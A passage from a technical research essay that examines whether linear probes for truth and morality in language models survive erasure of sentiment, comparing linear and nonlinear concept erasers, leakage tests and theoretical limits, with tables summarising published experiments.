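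Results for claims about disease, crime or war are harder to predict because truth and sentiment may be correlated in the dataset. Suppose 70% of the pleasant claims and 30% of the unpleasant ones are true, and that truths and falsehoods with the same sentiment are still four standard deviations apart after LEACE. The formula from *Erasing the Wrong Thing* then predicts an AUROC of about 0.955 for distinguishing pleasant truths from unpleasant falsehoods, compared with 0.998 when both statements have the same sentiment. This loss would occur even if the model represented truth and sentiment entirely separately. With balanced labels, I expect these claims to behave much like neutral facts, though probes could still transfer poorly between pleasant and unpleasant claims if the truth direction depends on sentiment.

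Whether a statement about feelings, such as "I like her", is true depends on how the speaker feels, so erasing all trace of those feelings should also remove the evidence that the statement is true. A truth probe could therefore fail after this erasure even if it had not been confusing truth with sentiment.

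## Results for morality

No published study seems to have erased sentiment before probing for morality either. The available evidence comes from experiments, nearly all from 2026, that compare moral judgment with other kinds of approval. They suggest that erasing sentiment would weaken a moral probe more than a truth probe, but the effect should depend on what the probe is meant to detect.

### Why morality is harder to separate

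People usually describe wrongdoing in unpleasant terms, so in most collections of moral examples the moral label nearly matches the sentiment label. If 90% of the pleasant sentences and 10% of the unpleasant ones describe good conduct, and the other assumptions match the truth example, the formula from *Erasing the Wrong Thing* predicts an AUROC of only 0.71 for separating pleasant good deeds from unpleasant bad ones after LEACE.

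Balanced data would solve that problem, but a lower score after erasure still wouldn't prove that the probe had confused morality with something else. Suffering is often the reason an act is wrong. For example, beating someone is wrong largely because it hurts, so an eraser that removes information about how unpleasant the beating was also removes evidence that a sensible judge would use.

Researchers use "moral probe" both for probes that separate right from wrong and for probes that separate text about moral matters from neutral text. The second kind should give high scores to both a murder and a rescue. Erasing sentiment is mainly a risk for probes that separate right from wrong.

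### Good deeds, good grammar and high prices

Cho and colleagues tested whether models distinguish moral goodness from correct grammar and high prices. They started with 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral. They wrote each sentence in four versions with increasingly bad grammar, which gave 68 sentences. They made a second set of 68 by adding an irrelevant object at four price levels. In the sentence about donating a kidney, for example, the nurse wears a $25 Casio watch in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another.

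One group of 67 English speakers rated the first set for morality, and another 67 rated it for grammar. People distinguished morality from grammar, with a correlation of only 0.05 between the average ratings. The moral ratings also had a correlation of 0.05 with the retail prices of the objects in the second set.

The models then rated the same sentences. This table shows how closely eight models' grammar and price ratings followed the property they were supposed to measure, and how closely they followed human ratings of morality.

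| Model | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and morality | Price ratings and real prices | Price ratings and morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
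| GLM-4.5 Air | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Qwen2.5 7B did worst. Its price ratings followed the morality of the sentence much more closely than the price of the object. On a scale from −10 to +10 for grammar, it gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water. Across models, the number of parameters had almost no correlation with the strength of the effect.

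Bad deeds lowered the models' ratings of good grammar, but bad grammar didn't lower their ratings of good deeds. All eight models' moral ratings had a correlation of at least 0.91 with human moral ratings, at most 0.06 with human grammar ratings, and about zero with price.

Crimes and grammatical errors might both lower ratings because they are unusual in text. To check this, Cho and colleagues chose versions of the sentences that were about equally predictable for Qwen2.5 7B at every level of grammar. The model's moral and grammar ratings still had a correlation of 0.40.

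The activations overlap too. For each kind of value, the researchers computed a difference-of-means direction from separate examples and measured the test sentences' positions along it. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, positions along the morality and grammar directions had a correlation of 0.75. In the same model, the correlation between morality and price was 0.37 in an early layer but −0.80 at layer 17. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B also had negative correlations between morality and price in their middle layers. This change of sign is hard to reconcile with a single "goodness" direction that represents all three kinds of value throughout the model.

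Sentiment could explain much of the effect. The sentences vary grammar and price independently of morality, but they don't do the same for pleasantness, and most of the good deeds are also heart-warming. Cho and colleagues suspect that models learn the overlap from the many uses of "good" and other positive or negative words. The examples used for their morality direction are a little less one-sided. One of the good deeds is smuggling water into a war zone every night at the risk of being shot, which is admirable but not pleasant.

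### Flipping a direction is not erasing it

The researchers also intervened on the morality direction while the models were rating sentences. Deleting it didn't give reliable results in their validation tests, so they flipped it instead. If d is the morality direction scaled to length 1, flipping subtracts twice as much as a projection would:

x → x − 2(d·x)d

The researchers flipped the direction at every token, in one layer at a time, so a position of 3 along d became −3 instead of 0.

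In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, flipping lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human norms from 0.92 to 0.68. It also raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Grammar ratings improved too, by different amounts in different layers. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the sizes of animals, didn't change consistently.

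The morality direction therefore affects how the model rates grammar and price. But flipping removes no information, because a second flip restores the original activation. A moral probe trained on flipped activations would do exactly as well as one trained on the originals. If the model's moral ratings depended only on this direction, the flip should have reversed them. They were still fairly accurate, so the model also seems to use moral information from elsewhere.

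The better price ratings are also harder to interpret than they look. Suppose a model's rating is

rating = price + k × morality

where price and morality are uncorrelated and vary equally. With k = 2, the rating's correlation with price is 1/√5, or 0.45. If the whole influence of morality passes through the flipped direction, k becomes −2 and the correlation is still 0.45. If only half of it does, the flipped half cancels the other half, and the correlation rises to 1. In this simple model, flipping helps only when part of the influence takes another route. An improvement after flipping therefore doesn't show that morality has stopped affecting the rating by every route.

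A useful comparison would be to fit a sentiment eraser on unrelated text, apply it while the model rates grammar and price, and check whether the ratings improve as much as they did after the flip. If so, the interference would probably come from sentiment rather than from morality itself.

### A shared direction for approval

The experiments by Liga and colleagues come closer to separating moral judgment from approval in general. They wrote pairs of short phrases, one describing something better and the other something worse, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Five annotators who didn't know the purpose of the study rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227. In 80 of these, the difference was moral. In another 107, which the study calls "normative", it concerned prudence, manners, aesthetics or evidence. The remaining 40 were descriptive and involved no judgment of conduct,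 such as a harvest after steady rain or after a drought.

Each phrase ended in "is" or "is morally", and the researchers compared the probabilities of positive and negative next words. In this study, the same components shifted moral and other verdicts to a similar extent. The researchers had used older moral examples to choose ten attention heads (components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one) in each of the 14 models. On the new pairs, these heads accounted for the same share of the total effect in moral as in normative judgments when the prompt included "morally" (a ratio of 1.00), and for a slightly smaller share when it didn't (0.90).

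A steering experiment gives more direct evidence about sentiment. The researchers computed a "stance direction" by averaging the activations for the better versions of the moral and normative pairs and subtracting the average for the worse versions. In all 14 models, adding this direction three quarters of the way through the model made its judgments of moral, normative and descriptive phrases more favourable. One step along the direction usually moved the score by 70% to 150% of the original gap between the better and worse versions.

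The cosines between directions computed from moral pairs alone and from normative pairs alone were 0.72 to 0.94. The direction from descriptive pairs was nearly as close, at 0.62 to 0.88. This direction roughly represents pleasantness, since descriptive pairs, such as steady rain and drought, differ in how welcome they are and not in anyone's conduct.

By the same rough forecast as for truth, deleting the pleasantness direction would leave 78% of the difference between right and wrong in a model with a cosine of 0.62, and 47% in one with a cosine of 0.88. Under the same assumptions as before, AUROC would fall from 0.998 to between 0.91 and 0.99, so the probe would still work.

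The forecast could be too high because the prompts asked for an evaluation and began with two examples, a sunny day labeled good and a flat tire labeled bad. Part of the shared direction may therefore represent the coming verdict, as with the Valence-Assent Axis, and the overlap might be smaller for plain statements. The forecast could also be too low because the researchers estimated the descriptive direction from only 40 pairs, and random errors tend to make two directions look less similar than they are.

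### The part specific to morality

The models represent which standard applies to a phrase. Liga and colleagues gave them a few examples and asked them to complete "is a matter of" after each phrase. The models gave the annotators' standard the highest probability 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But this information contributed little to the verdicts. In eight of the smaller models, the researchers built a direction from words such as "morality" and "ethics", then removed it or replaced it with the direction of another standard. The preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by 2% to 11%, and in seven of the eight models, it fell less or not at all for the other kinds of pair.

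Even this small moral component may contain some sentiment. The researchers computed the average difference between moral and normative phrases. Adding this difference made the models more likely to call something a moral matter. When the prompt didn't include the word "morally", it also lowered the models' evaluations of every kind of phrase. The researchers attribute the lower evaluations mostly to the negative tone of moral content in their pairs.

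Some further pairs, called twins, give better evidence that the information isn't just about tone. Both members of a twin describe the same situation, but the consequences fall on other people in the moral member and on the person acting in the other. For example, a driver sets off without fastening a child's seatbelt in one and without fastening their own in the other. A classifier trained on the main pairs identified the moral member in about 90% of 35 twins. Danger to a child may still be more upsetting to read about, so the twins reduce the difference in sentiment without removing it.

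This classifier detects whether something is a moral matter. A probe for that might work almost as well after sentiment is erased, but this would not show that the activations still distinguish right from wrong.

### Could the common part of morality be emotion?

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* also studied probes for morality, using six categories from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides morality into concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each category, it trained a linear probe to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones of similar length, structure and topic. In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, the probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26 with each other, so they were distinct but partly aligned.

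For comparison, the study trained six non-moral probes the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was only 0.013, so not every probe of this kind learns the part that the moral directions have in common.

The moral directions could still reflect emotion. Sentiment is the only emotional concept among the six used for comparison, and there is no reason to expect its direction to resemble the one for tense. The low average similarity among these six therefore does not show how closely sentiment resembles the moral directions. The study acknowledges this gap and names the missing control, probes that compare emotional but non-moral text with neutral text.

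Even if the part common to the directions were entirely emotional, deleting it would leave most of what distinguishes each category from neutral text. With an average cosine of 0.26, the common part would account for about 26% of each direction's squared length, so deleting it would leave √0.74, or 86%, of the length. Difference-of-means directions, which are more relevant to LEACE, had a higher average cosine of 0.41 in the first layer, which would leave 77% of the length.

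A standard sentiment eraser might not remove what the moral sentences have in common. If they include both kind and cruel acts, they are more likely to share emotional intensity than pleasantness. An eraser fitted to "pleasant" and "unpleasant" labels can leave intensity in place.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison, between about 200 short scenarios for each of five moral foundations and a similar number about breaches of social convention. They checked the scenarios for sentiment with VADER, a program that scores text from −1 to +1 using a list of positive and negative words. Average scores ranged from −0.19 for authority to +0.21 for loyalty, with +0.01 for social conventions. They conclude that a single direction for negative sentiment is unlikely to explain all five moral directions.

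That conclusion is reasonable, but each direction could still contain some sentiment of its own. Scores vary so little within a category that the authority and loyalty scenarios differ from the social ones by about 1.0 and 0.8 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, word tone alone would separate authority from convention with an AUROC of about 0.76. The check also doesn't detect unpleasant events described in neutral words.

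To test the directions on ordinary writing, Yu and colleagues applied them to Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral foundation. In the seven models without instruction training, the directions separated each foundation's posts from the comparison posts by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations at the best layer. The tone of the original scenarios could have increased or reduced these modest differences. To find out, someone could erase sentiment from both the scenarios and the posts, recompute the five directions and repeat the comparison.

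### Adding emotions to a moral judgment

If a model's moral judgments rely on sentiment, adding an emotion to a situation should shift those judgments. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested this on seven models with six positive and six negative emotions. On average, the positive emotions changed moral ratings by −0.12 to +1.21, depending on the model, and the negative ones by −1.15 to +0.15.

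Relief and remorse stood out because relief is pleasant but often lowered ratings, while remorse is unpleasant but tended to raise them. The table's figures for these two emotions are approximate because they were calculated from the study's averages with and without them, assuming that all the emotions count equally.

| Model | Five other positive emotions | Relief | Five other negative emotions | Remorse |
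|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.24 | −0.7 | −0.98 | +1.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.60 | −0.2 | −0.68 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | +1.24 | +1.1 | −1.46 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | +1.01 | −1.2 | −0.38 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.90 | +0.2 | −0.04 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.23 | −0.4 | −0.47 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.01 | −0.8 | −0.37 | +0.8 |

The ten ordinary emotions mostly shifted ratings in the direction that sentiment would predict, strongly in Qwen3 8B and weakly in GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. But remorse raised ratings in all seven models, which pleasantness alone can't explain. The ratings seem to depend partly on what an emotion implies about a person, and being sorry for a wrong counts in someone's favour. Not every shift is a mistake, because feelings can affect how much blame a person deserves.

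These are changes in the models' answers, and a probe might behave differently. Researchers could test a probe on the same material. If the ordinary emotions shifted a moral probe's scores before sentiment erasure but not afterwards, while remorse still raised them, the erasure would have removed a bias and left some moral information in place.

### Sentences that separate right from pleasant

The most useful test sentences describe painful but right acts and pleasant but wrong ones, because a morality probe and a pleasantness probe should give them opposite scores. Two other comparisons help by holding one property roughly constant. The table's last two columns give the AUROC that each kind of probe should ideally reach. The examples are invented, except the raffle one, which comes from Liga and colleagues.

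| Comparison | Example | Probe for morality only | Probe for pleasantness only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painful but right against pleasant but wrong | Holding a screaming child still while a doctor stitches her cut; enjoying a superb bottle of stolen wine | 1 | 0 |
| Same pleasure, different permission | Eating a cake that a flatmate left for you; eating one that she left for her guests | 1 | 0.5 |
| Good luck against bad luck | Winning a raffle at a village fair; losing it | 0.5 | 1 |

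The first comparison can't detect a small influence of sentiment. In the toy model, where y is morality and z is pleasantness, a probe that computes y + 0.6z scores painful but right acts 0.4 and pleasant but wrong ones −0.4. It therefore ranks every pair correctly even though sentiment affects its scores. The influence is visible in the raffle example, where the probe scores winning higher than losing even though neither is a moral achievement.

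Pairs about luck could also supply the data for fitting the eraser. They contain no right or wrong conduct, so a correlation between sentiment and moral labels can't tilt the estimated sentiment direction towards morality. Liga and colleagues have 58 such pairs, which three language models checked, but an eraser would need thousands of examples. An eraser fitted to pairs about luck might also miss sentiment that appears only in descriptions of conduct, such as the unpleasantness of cruelty. Before trusting the moral probe's score, an experimenter would have to train a new sentiment probe on erased sentences about right and wrong acts, and test it separately on the right acts and the wrong acts.

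## Sentiment that linear erasure leaves behind, and what it implies

After LEACE, pleasant and unpleasant texts have the same average activation, so an ordinary linear probe can't tell them apart. Their activations may still differ in how widely they spread or where they cluster, and a nonlinear probe can use these differences to detect sentiment. Finding sentiment this way rarely shows that the model entangles it with truth or morality, because sentiment can survive linear erasure for several reasons, some of which involve neither.

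### Testing for leakage

An experimenter should train several kinds of nonlinear probe on the erased activations, because each is good at finding different patterns. A *multilayer network* passes the activation through one or more layers of simple nonlinear units before predicting the label. A *kernel machine*, such as a support vector machine (SVM) with a curved boundary, compares the activation with training examples using a similarity score that usually falls with distance. A *nearest-neighbours* probe gives each text the most common label among the training texts closest to it. The experimenter should report the highest score any of these probes reaches on new statements.

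One kind of probe isn't enough to check whether a concept has been erased. In one trial in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) edited activations with a single network trained to hide a concept. The networks they used as probes then scored at chance, but a kernel SVM scored about 80%. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the probe networks, those networks did about as well as the SVM. The information had been there all along, but the networks had failed to learn it. The eraser was nonlinear, so the 80% doesn't measure what LEACE leaves behind, but probes could fail in the same way after any eraser.

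Their standard test takes the highest accuracy from ten runs, three with a two-layer network and seven with differently tuned SVMs. A deeper network and random forests (collections of decision trees) found less than these ten. Akbari and colleagues also check whether a flexible probe can fit its own training data. If it can't, the two groups probably overlap almost completely, but a good fit is little evidence that they differ, because a flexible probe can memorise a limited number of points in a high-dimensional space whatever their labels.

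Taking the best of ten scores slightly overstates leakage. With 400 balanced test statements, the best of ten independent probes would score about 54% on average even if no sentiment were left. Choosing the strongest probe on separate validation data avoids this, and so does comparing the result with the same procedure run on shuffled labels. With a hand-written dataset, understating leakage is more likely, because a few hundred statements may be too few for a nonlinear probe to learn a real pattern. If the probe's score is still rising as examples are added, the final score understates the leakage.

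### How much linear erasers leave

Most of the leakage experiments described here erased gender or the dialect of a tweet's writer, which several papers label "race", and none erased sentiment. They show how badly linear erasure can fail against nonlinear probes, but the failure could be larger or smaller for sentiment.

Some of the worst results come from an early comparison in *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023), which erased gender from word vectors and then trained two new SVMs to predict gender, one linear and one with a curved boundary. After INLP, the linear SVM's accuracy was 55.0% and the curved one's was 94.4%. After R-LACE, the accuracies were 53.8% and 92.5%. A kernel version of R-LACE, designed to resist nonlinear probes, did no better, at 60.0% and 96.2%, because hiding a concept from one kernel doesn't hide it from another. The paper's own method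 trains a network to predict gender, moves each vector approximately onto the network's decision boundary, and repeats with a new network. It reduced the curved SVM's accuracy to 69.9%.

*MANCE* tested the erasure of gender, sycophancy and response safety in 13 larger and newer language models, with up to 27 billion parameters. After LEACE, a newly trained network beat the majority rate by an average of 18.6 percentage points across the 39 combinations of model and concept, compared with 13.6 points after INLP. Leakage varied widely between concepts, because linear methods had already removed sycophancy. If sycophancy contributed almost nothing to the LEACE average, the leakage for gender and safety must have averaged about 28 points.

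Much of this leakage seems to come from a difference in spread between the two classes. The same study added a step after LEACE that deletes the two directions along which the spreads differ most, and this cut the average leakage from 18.6 points to 8.9. Sentiment could easily leave a similar trace. If the unpleasant texts in a dataset range from a missed bus to a massacre, while the pleasant ones are all mild, the unpleasant activations will spread further along any direction for emotional intensity. Comparing the covariance matrices of the two groups would reveal this without training a nonlinear probe.

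Linear erasure probably leaves some trace of sentiment, since a single direction captured only a small part of the difference between good and bad events in an experiment by Du and colleagues.

### What nonlinear erasers cost

A nonlinear eraser tries to give both groups the same whole distribution of activations. To do so, it needs a measure of how far the activations still depend on the label. Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which they estimate from n examples as

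HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

Entry (i, j) of K is the similarity between activations i and j, the same entry of L is the similarity between their labels, and H subtracts averages. HSIC is large when texts with similar activations tend to have the same label. With a suitable similarity function and unlimited data, it is zero only if activation and label are independent. Obliviator trains a network to lower the HSIC between its output and the erased concept while keeping the HSIC between its output and the original activation high. It then rearranges the output so that the remaining information is easier to preserve, and repeats both steps.

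*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) describes a simpler approach called LEOPARD. Its stronger version first removes the linear signal with a projection based on LEACE, then learns a second projection, onto fewer dimensions, that makes the two distributions as similar as possible. Keeping fewer dimensions removes more of the concept.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) trains an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder turns the activation into a code, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the code and the concept label. A penalty on HSIC pushes the concept out of the code. Since the decoder receives the label separately, the code only needs to contain everything else.

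Researchers have tested all three methods by erasing gender from BERT activations of biographies and predicting each person's profession. The first five rows of the table, which include two older nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, come from Saillenfest and Lemberger. The last three come from Simai and colleagues, who used different probes, so small differences between the two groups of rows mean little. Always guessing the more common gender is right about 54% of the time.

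| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator | About 56% | About 56% |
| Obliviator, using profession labels | About 56% | About 61% |
| Encoder and decoder | About 56% | About 74% |

In a similar experiment, LEACE lowered profession accuracy by only two points, but nonlinear probes could still recover gender. The wide range in the table shows that much of the loss depends on the method, and the newest eraser causes far less of it than the others.

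Part of the loss in accuracy comes from the data, since gender predicts profession. On tweets balanced for dialect and mood, FaRM and KRaM reduced accuracy at identifying the dialect from 88.0% to 53.7%, while accuracy at telling happy tweets from sad ones fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. Akbari and colleagues varied the balance in a similar dataset. The table shows mood accuracy before erasure and after Obliviator had reduced dialect accuracy to 55%.

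| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Mood accuracy before | Mood accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

They attribute the growing loss to a biased estimate of how much activations depend on dialect. A better estimate wouldn't have prevented the loss entirely, because mood predicts dialect in a skewed sample.

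*MANCE* limits the damage differently, by moving each activation only along directions in which nearby natural activations vary, to make the concept harder for a trained network to detect. The strongest version brought leakage to within half a point of chance in 34 of the 39 combinations without lowering accuracy on a control concept by more than five points. Obliviator did so in 13. But the study used one network to guide the erasure and another to check it, so a kernel machine might find more leakage.

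A nonlinear eraser also needs extra care in a truth test. The version of Obliviator that uses target labels is unsuitable because it would be trained to keep truth readable. Even without those labels, a nonlinear eraser can rearrange the activations so that a linear probe can read truth more easily than before. A fair baseline is the same network trained without the sentiment penalty.

### Leakage in the toy model

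The toy model stores both concepts linearly, yet a nonlinear probe can still find sentiment after linear erasure. On the invented dataset, where the labels have a correlation of 0.8, LEACE removes a tilted direction and leaves one coordinate, which has four possible values when there is no noise.

| Value left | Statement | Sentiment | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.893 | Pleasant and false | + | 5% |
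| −0.099 | Unpleasant and false | − | 45% |
| 0.099 | Pleasant and true | + | 45% |
| 0.893 | Unpleasant and true | − | 5% |

The pleasant and unpleasant values each average zero, so the coordinate has no covariance with sentiment and logistic regression learns nothing from it. A single threshold at zero still identifies sentiment 90% of the time, because it separates true statements from false ones and truth predicts sentiment 90% of the time in this dataset. Adding thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5 raises accuracy to 100%, because sentiment alternates across the four resulting intervals. A multilayer network or a nearest-neighbours probe could easily learn this pattern.

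The nonlinear pattern comes from the correlated labels, although an experimenter who saw only the 100% might conclude that the model encodes sentiment nonlinearly. An eraser fitted on balanced data would leave only ±0.8, depending on truth, and no probe could recover sentiment from that.

Noise can hide the remaining sentiment. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate, as before, even the best possible probe identifies sentiment correctly only about 55% of the time across the whole dataset, but a linear probe reaches an AUROC of 0.87 on true statements alone. Testing true and false statements separately can therefore reveal more than using a stronger probe.

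The experimenter can also look for the cause of the remaining sentiment by training a linear sentiment probe on true statements only and testing it on false ones. The table shows what to expect from three causes in simple cases.

| Cause of leakage | Linear probe on new true statements | Same probe on false statements |
|---|---|---|
| The eraser was fitted on correlated labels | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
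| The truth direction changes with sentiment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
| Pleasant and unpleasant texts differ only in spread | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The correlated eraser leaves pleasant statements lower than unpleasant ones among both truths and falsehoods, so a sentiment probe trained on one group also works on the other. If truth has a component that reverses with sentiment, the probe's answers are reversed on the other group. A poorly estimated eraser can also leave sentiment that a probe detects in both groups, but then a linear probe trained on all the statements should detect it too, and fitting the eraser on more examples should reduce it.

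### Limits on perfect erasure

When truth and sentiment are correlated, perfect erasure puts a hard limit on how well any probe can read truth afterwards.

If the erased activations are independent of sentiment, a truth probe has to label the same share, s, of pleasant and unpleasant statements as true. In the invented dataset, 90% of the pleasant statements are true, so the probe mislabels at least a fraction 0.9 − s of them. Only 10% of the unpleasant statements are true, so it mislabels at least s − 0.1 of those. Half the statements are pleasant, so the overall error is at least the average of these two fractions, which is 40%. The probe can't be more than 60% accurate, even if the model represents truth perfectly.

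With equal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant statements, the general limit on a truth probe's accuracy is 1 − β/2, where β is the difference between the share of pleasant statements that are true and the share of unpleasant statements that are true. If the shares are equal, β is 0 and accuracy can reach 100%. If a truth probe exceeds the limit on data with correlated labels, the activations must still contain information about sentiment, even if no probe has found it.

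*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a more general limit: a perfect eraser can keep at most the information that remains in the original activation once the concept label is known. In the toy model without noise, that is 1 bit per statement with balanced labels and 0.47 bits with a correlation of 0.8. The paper also constructs an eraser that reaches this limit when the two classes have the same list of probabilities, possibly in a different order. The toy model meets this condition because, at a correlation of 0.8, one kind of statement in each sentiment class has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Real activations are unlikely to meet it exactly.

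However, an eraser that keeps the most information may still not preserve truth. In the toy model, the construction gives one value to pleasant truths and unpleasant falsehoods, and another to unpleasant truths and pleasant falsehoods. The value shows only whether a statement's truth matches its sentiment. It keeps the full 0.47 bits and contains no information about sentiment, but a truth probe can do no better than chance. An eraser that makes some choices at random can keep the same amount of information and let a truth probe reach the 60% limit.

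Simai and colleagues simulated a milder version of this conflict. They generated artificial activations from a concept and three hidden quantities, one of which was related to the concept, and varied the strength of that relation. After they erased the concept, a nonlinear probe for it stayed near chance at every strength. The two unrelated quantities remained almost perfectly recoverable, but the related one became gradually harder to recover as the relation strengthened. Truth should likewise become harder to recover after sentiment is erased as the correlation between the two grows.

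Topic also puts a practical limit on how much sentiment an eraser can remove. When Simai and colleagues sorted prompts into 20 topics, the topic alone predicted whether a prompt was toxic with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. An eraser that left those topics readable couldn't lower a strong toxicity probe's accuracy below 71.4%. Topic predicts sentiment too, since texts about funerals are mostly sad and texts about weddings mostly happy. Balancing sentiment within each topic removes this limit, because topic then no longer predicts sentiment.

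### Three meanings of entanglement

Researchers use "entanglement" to mean at least three things. Two concepts may share directions in activation space, their labels may be correlated in a dataset, or the model may use them together when it produces an answer. Each can occur without the others, so each needs separate evidence.

| Meaning | Property of | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared directions | The model's activations | The cosine between difference-of-means directions, measured on balanced data |
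| Correlated labels | The dataset | The number of statements in each of the four cells |
| Shared causal use | The model's later computation | The effect on truth or moral answers when someone changes only sentiment |

Leakage after linear erasure doesn't settle any of these. In the balanced toy model, the truth and sentiment directions have a cosine of 0.6, but no probe can find sentiment after LEACE, so shared directions don't always cause leakage. Leakage can also occur without shared directions. For example, a coordinate unrelated to truth might always be 0 for unpleasant texts and randomly +1 or −1 for pleasant ones. Both groups average zero, so LEACE doesn't change this coordinate, and a network can read sentiment from it perfectly.

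A truth direction that changes with sentiment is an exception, because the model then represents the two concepts jointly. If this leakage persists with an eraser fitted on balanced data, it is evidence that truth and sentiment are entangled in the activations, even if the cosine between their average directions is zero.

A fall in the truth score is also ambiguous, because it can come from shared directions or from correlated labels. Neither shows that the model causally uses the same representation for sentiment and truth. The best evidence of shared causal use comes from interventions. For example, Liga and colleagues found the same attention heads behind moral and other verdicts, and Cho and colleagues changed price ratings by flipping a morality direction. In both studies, the shared influence could be general approval rather than sentiment.

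### Reading the two results together

The truth probe and the leakage test together have four possible outcomes. Each suggests an obvious conclusion but also has other explanations. The same table applies to morality, with moral labels in place of truth labels.

| Truth score | Sentiment | Tempting conclusion | Other explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | Doesn't leak | The model represents truth separately from sentiment | The sentiment probes were too weak, or the truth probe uses another clue, such as negation | Add a kernel probe and more examples, and balance the other clue |
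| Survives | Leaks | The truth probe still relies on sentiment | Sentiment has a separate nonlinear trace, or the topic gives it away | Train the truth probe on pleasant statements and test it on unpleasant ones |
| Falls | Doesn't leak | The truth probe was only reading sentiment | The labels are correlated, or the eraser damaged everything | Compare the score with the limit 1 − β/2, and erase an unrelated concept with the same method |
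| Falls | Leaks | The model can't separate truth from sentiment | Correlated labels tilted the erased direction, or the eraser had too few examples | Refit the eraser on more data with balanced labels |

When truth survives and sentiment leaks, which is probably the most likely result for neutral facts after LEACE, the leakage is less worrying than it looks. Suppose the surviving activations contained sentiment but no other information about truth. In the invented dataset, 90% of the true statements are pleasant, so their average activation would be

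0.9 × (pleasant average) + 0.1 × (unpleasant average)

For false statements, the weights would be 0.1 and 0.9. But LEACE has made the pleasant and unpleasant averages equal, so true and false statements would also have equal averages, and no linear truth probe could have a lower log loss than a constant guess. A linear truth probe that does better must use something besides the sentiment label, no matter how much sentiment a network can recover.

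This argument holds only if the two sentiment averages are equal in the test data as well as in the data used to fit the eraser. The sentiment label must also capture all the sentiment related to truth. If true statements are more pleasant than false ones even among those labeled "pleasant", a linear probe could use that difference. Finally, the truth probe must be linear. A nonlinear probe could use the leftover sentiment to guess truth, so it is a poor choice after linear erasure unless the labels are balanced.

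If a probe still predicts truth after erasure and the leakage test finds no sentiment, comparing the probe's accuracy with the limit of 1 − β/2 can reveal a mistake. A truth accuracy of 86% on data where the limit is 60% means that the leakage test missed some sentiment. With balanced data there is no such contradiction, and the result is about as good as this kind of test can produce. It still doesn't guarantee that the probe detects truth, since the general verdict that Lu and colleagues found, or a word such as "not", could also survive erasure.

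A fall in the truth score with no leakage is hardest to interpret after a nonlinear eraser, because the eraser may have removed more than sentiment. Akbari and colleagues found that erasing gender from GPT-2 activations with FaRM or KRaM reduced accuracy for profession almost to chance, but this doesn't show that GPT-2 represents professions only through gender. For morality, the eraser may also have removed information about suffering that a sound moral probe would need.

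If the truth probe's accuracy falls after erasure and sentiment can still be recovered, the eraser has worked poorly. This happens in the noisy toy model with correlated labels, where refitting the eraser on balanced labels fixes both problems. If balanced labels and more examples changed nothing in a real model, it would become more plausible that the truth direction depends on sentiment.

### Readable information and used information

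A strong probe may find a concept that the model itself never uses. If an activation represents "funeral", "daughter" and "rain", a large network trained as a probe could work out that the text is sad, even if the model never does. The more detail an activation contains about a text, the more properties a strong enough probe can compute from it. Voita and Titov's probe could even learn tags assigned to words at random. On this view, some nonlinear leakage is inevitable and reflects the probe's capacity more than the model's own use of sentiment.

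This objection is right about what probes can show, but experimenters can test whether a model uses information by changing the activation and seeing whether the output changes. They have run such tests for linear sentiment, including the deletion experiment on film reviews in Pythia-2.8b. None of the studies of nonlinear erasure described here shows whether a language model uses the sentiment that remains after LEACE.

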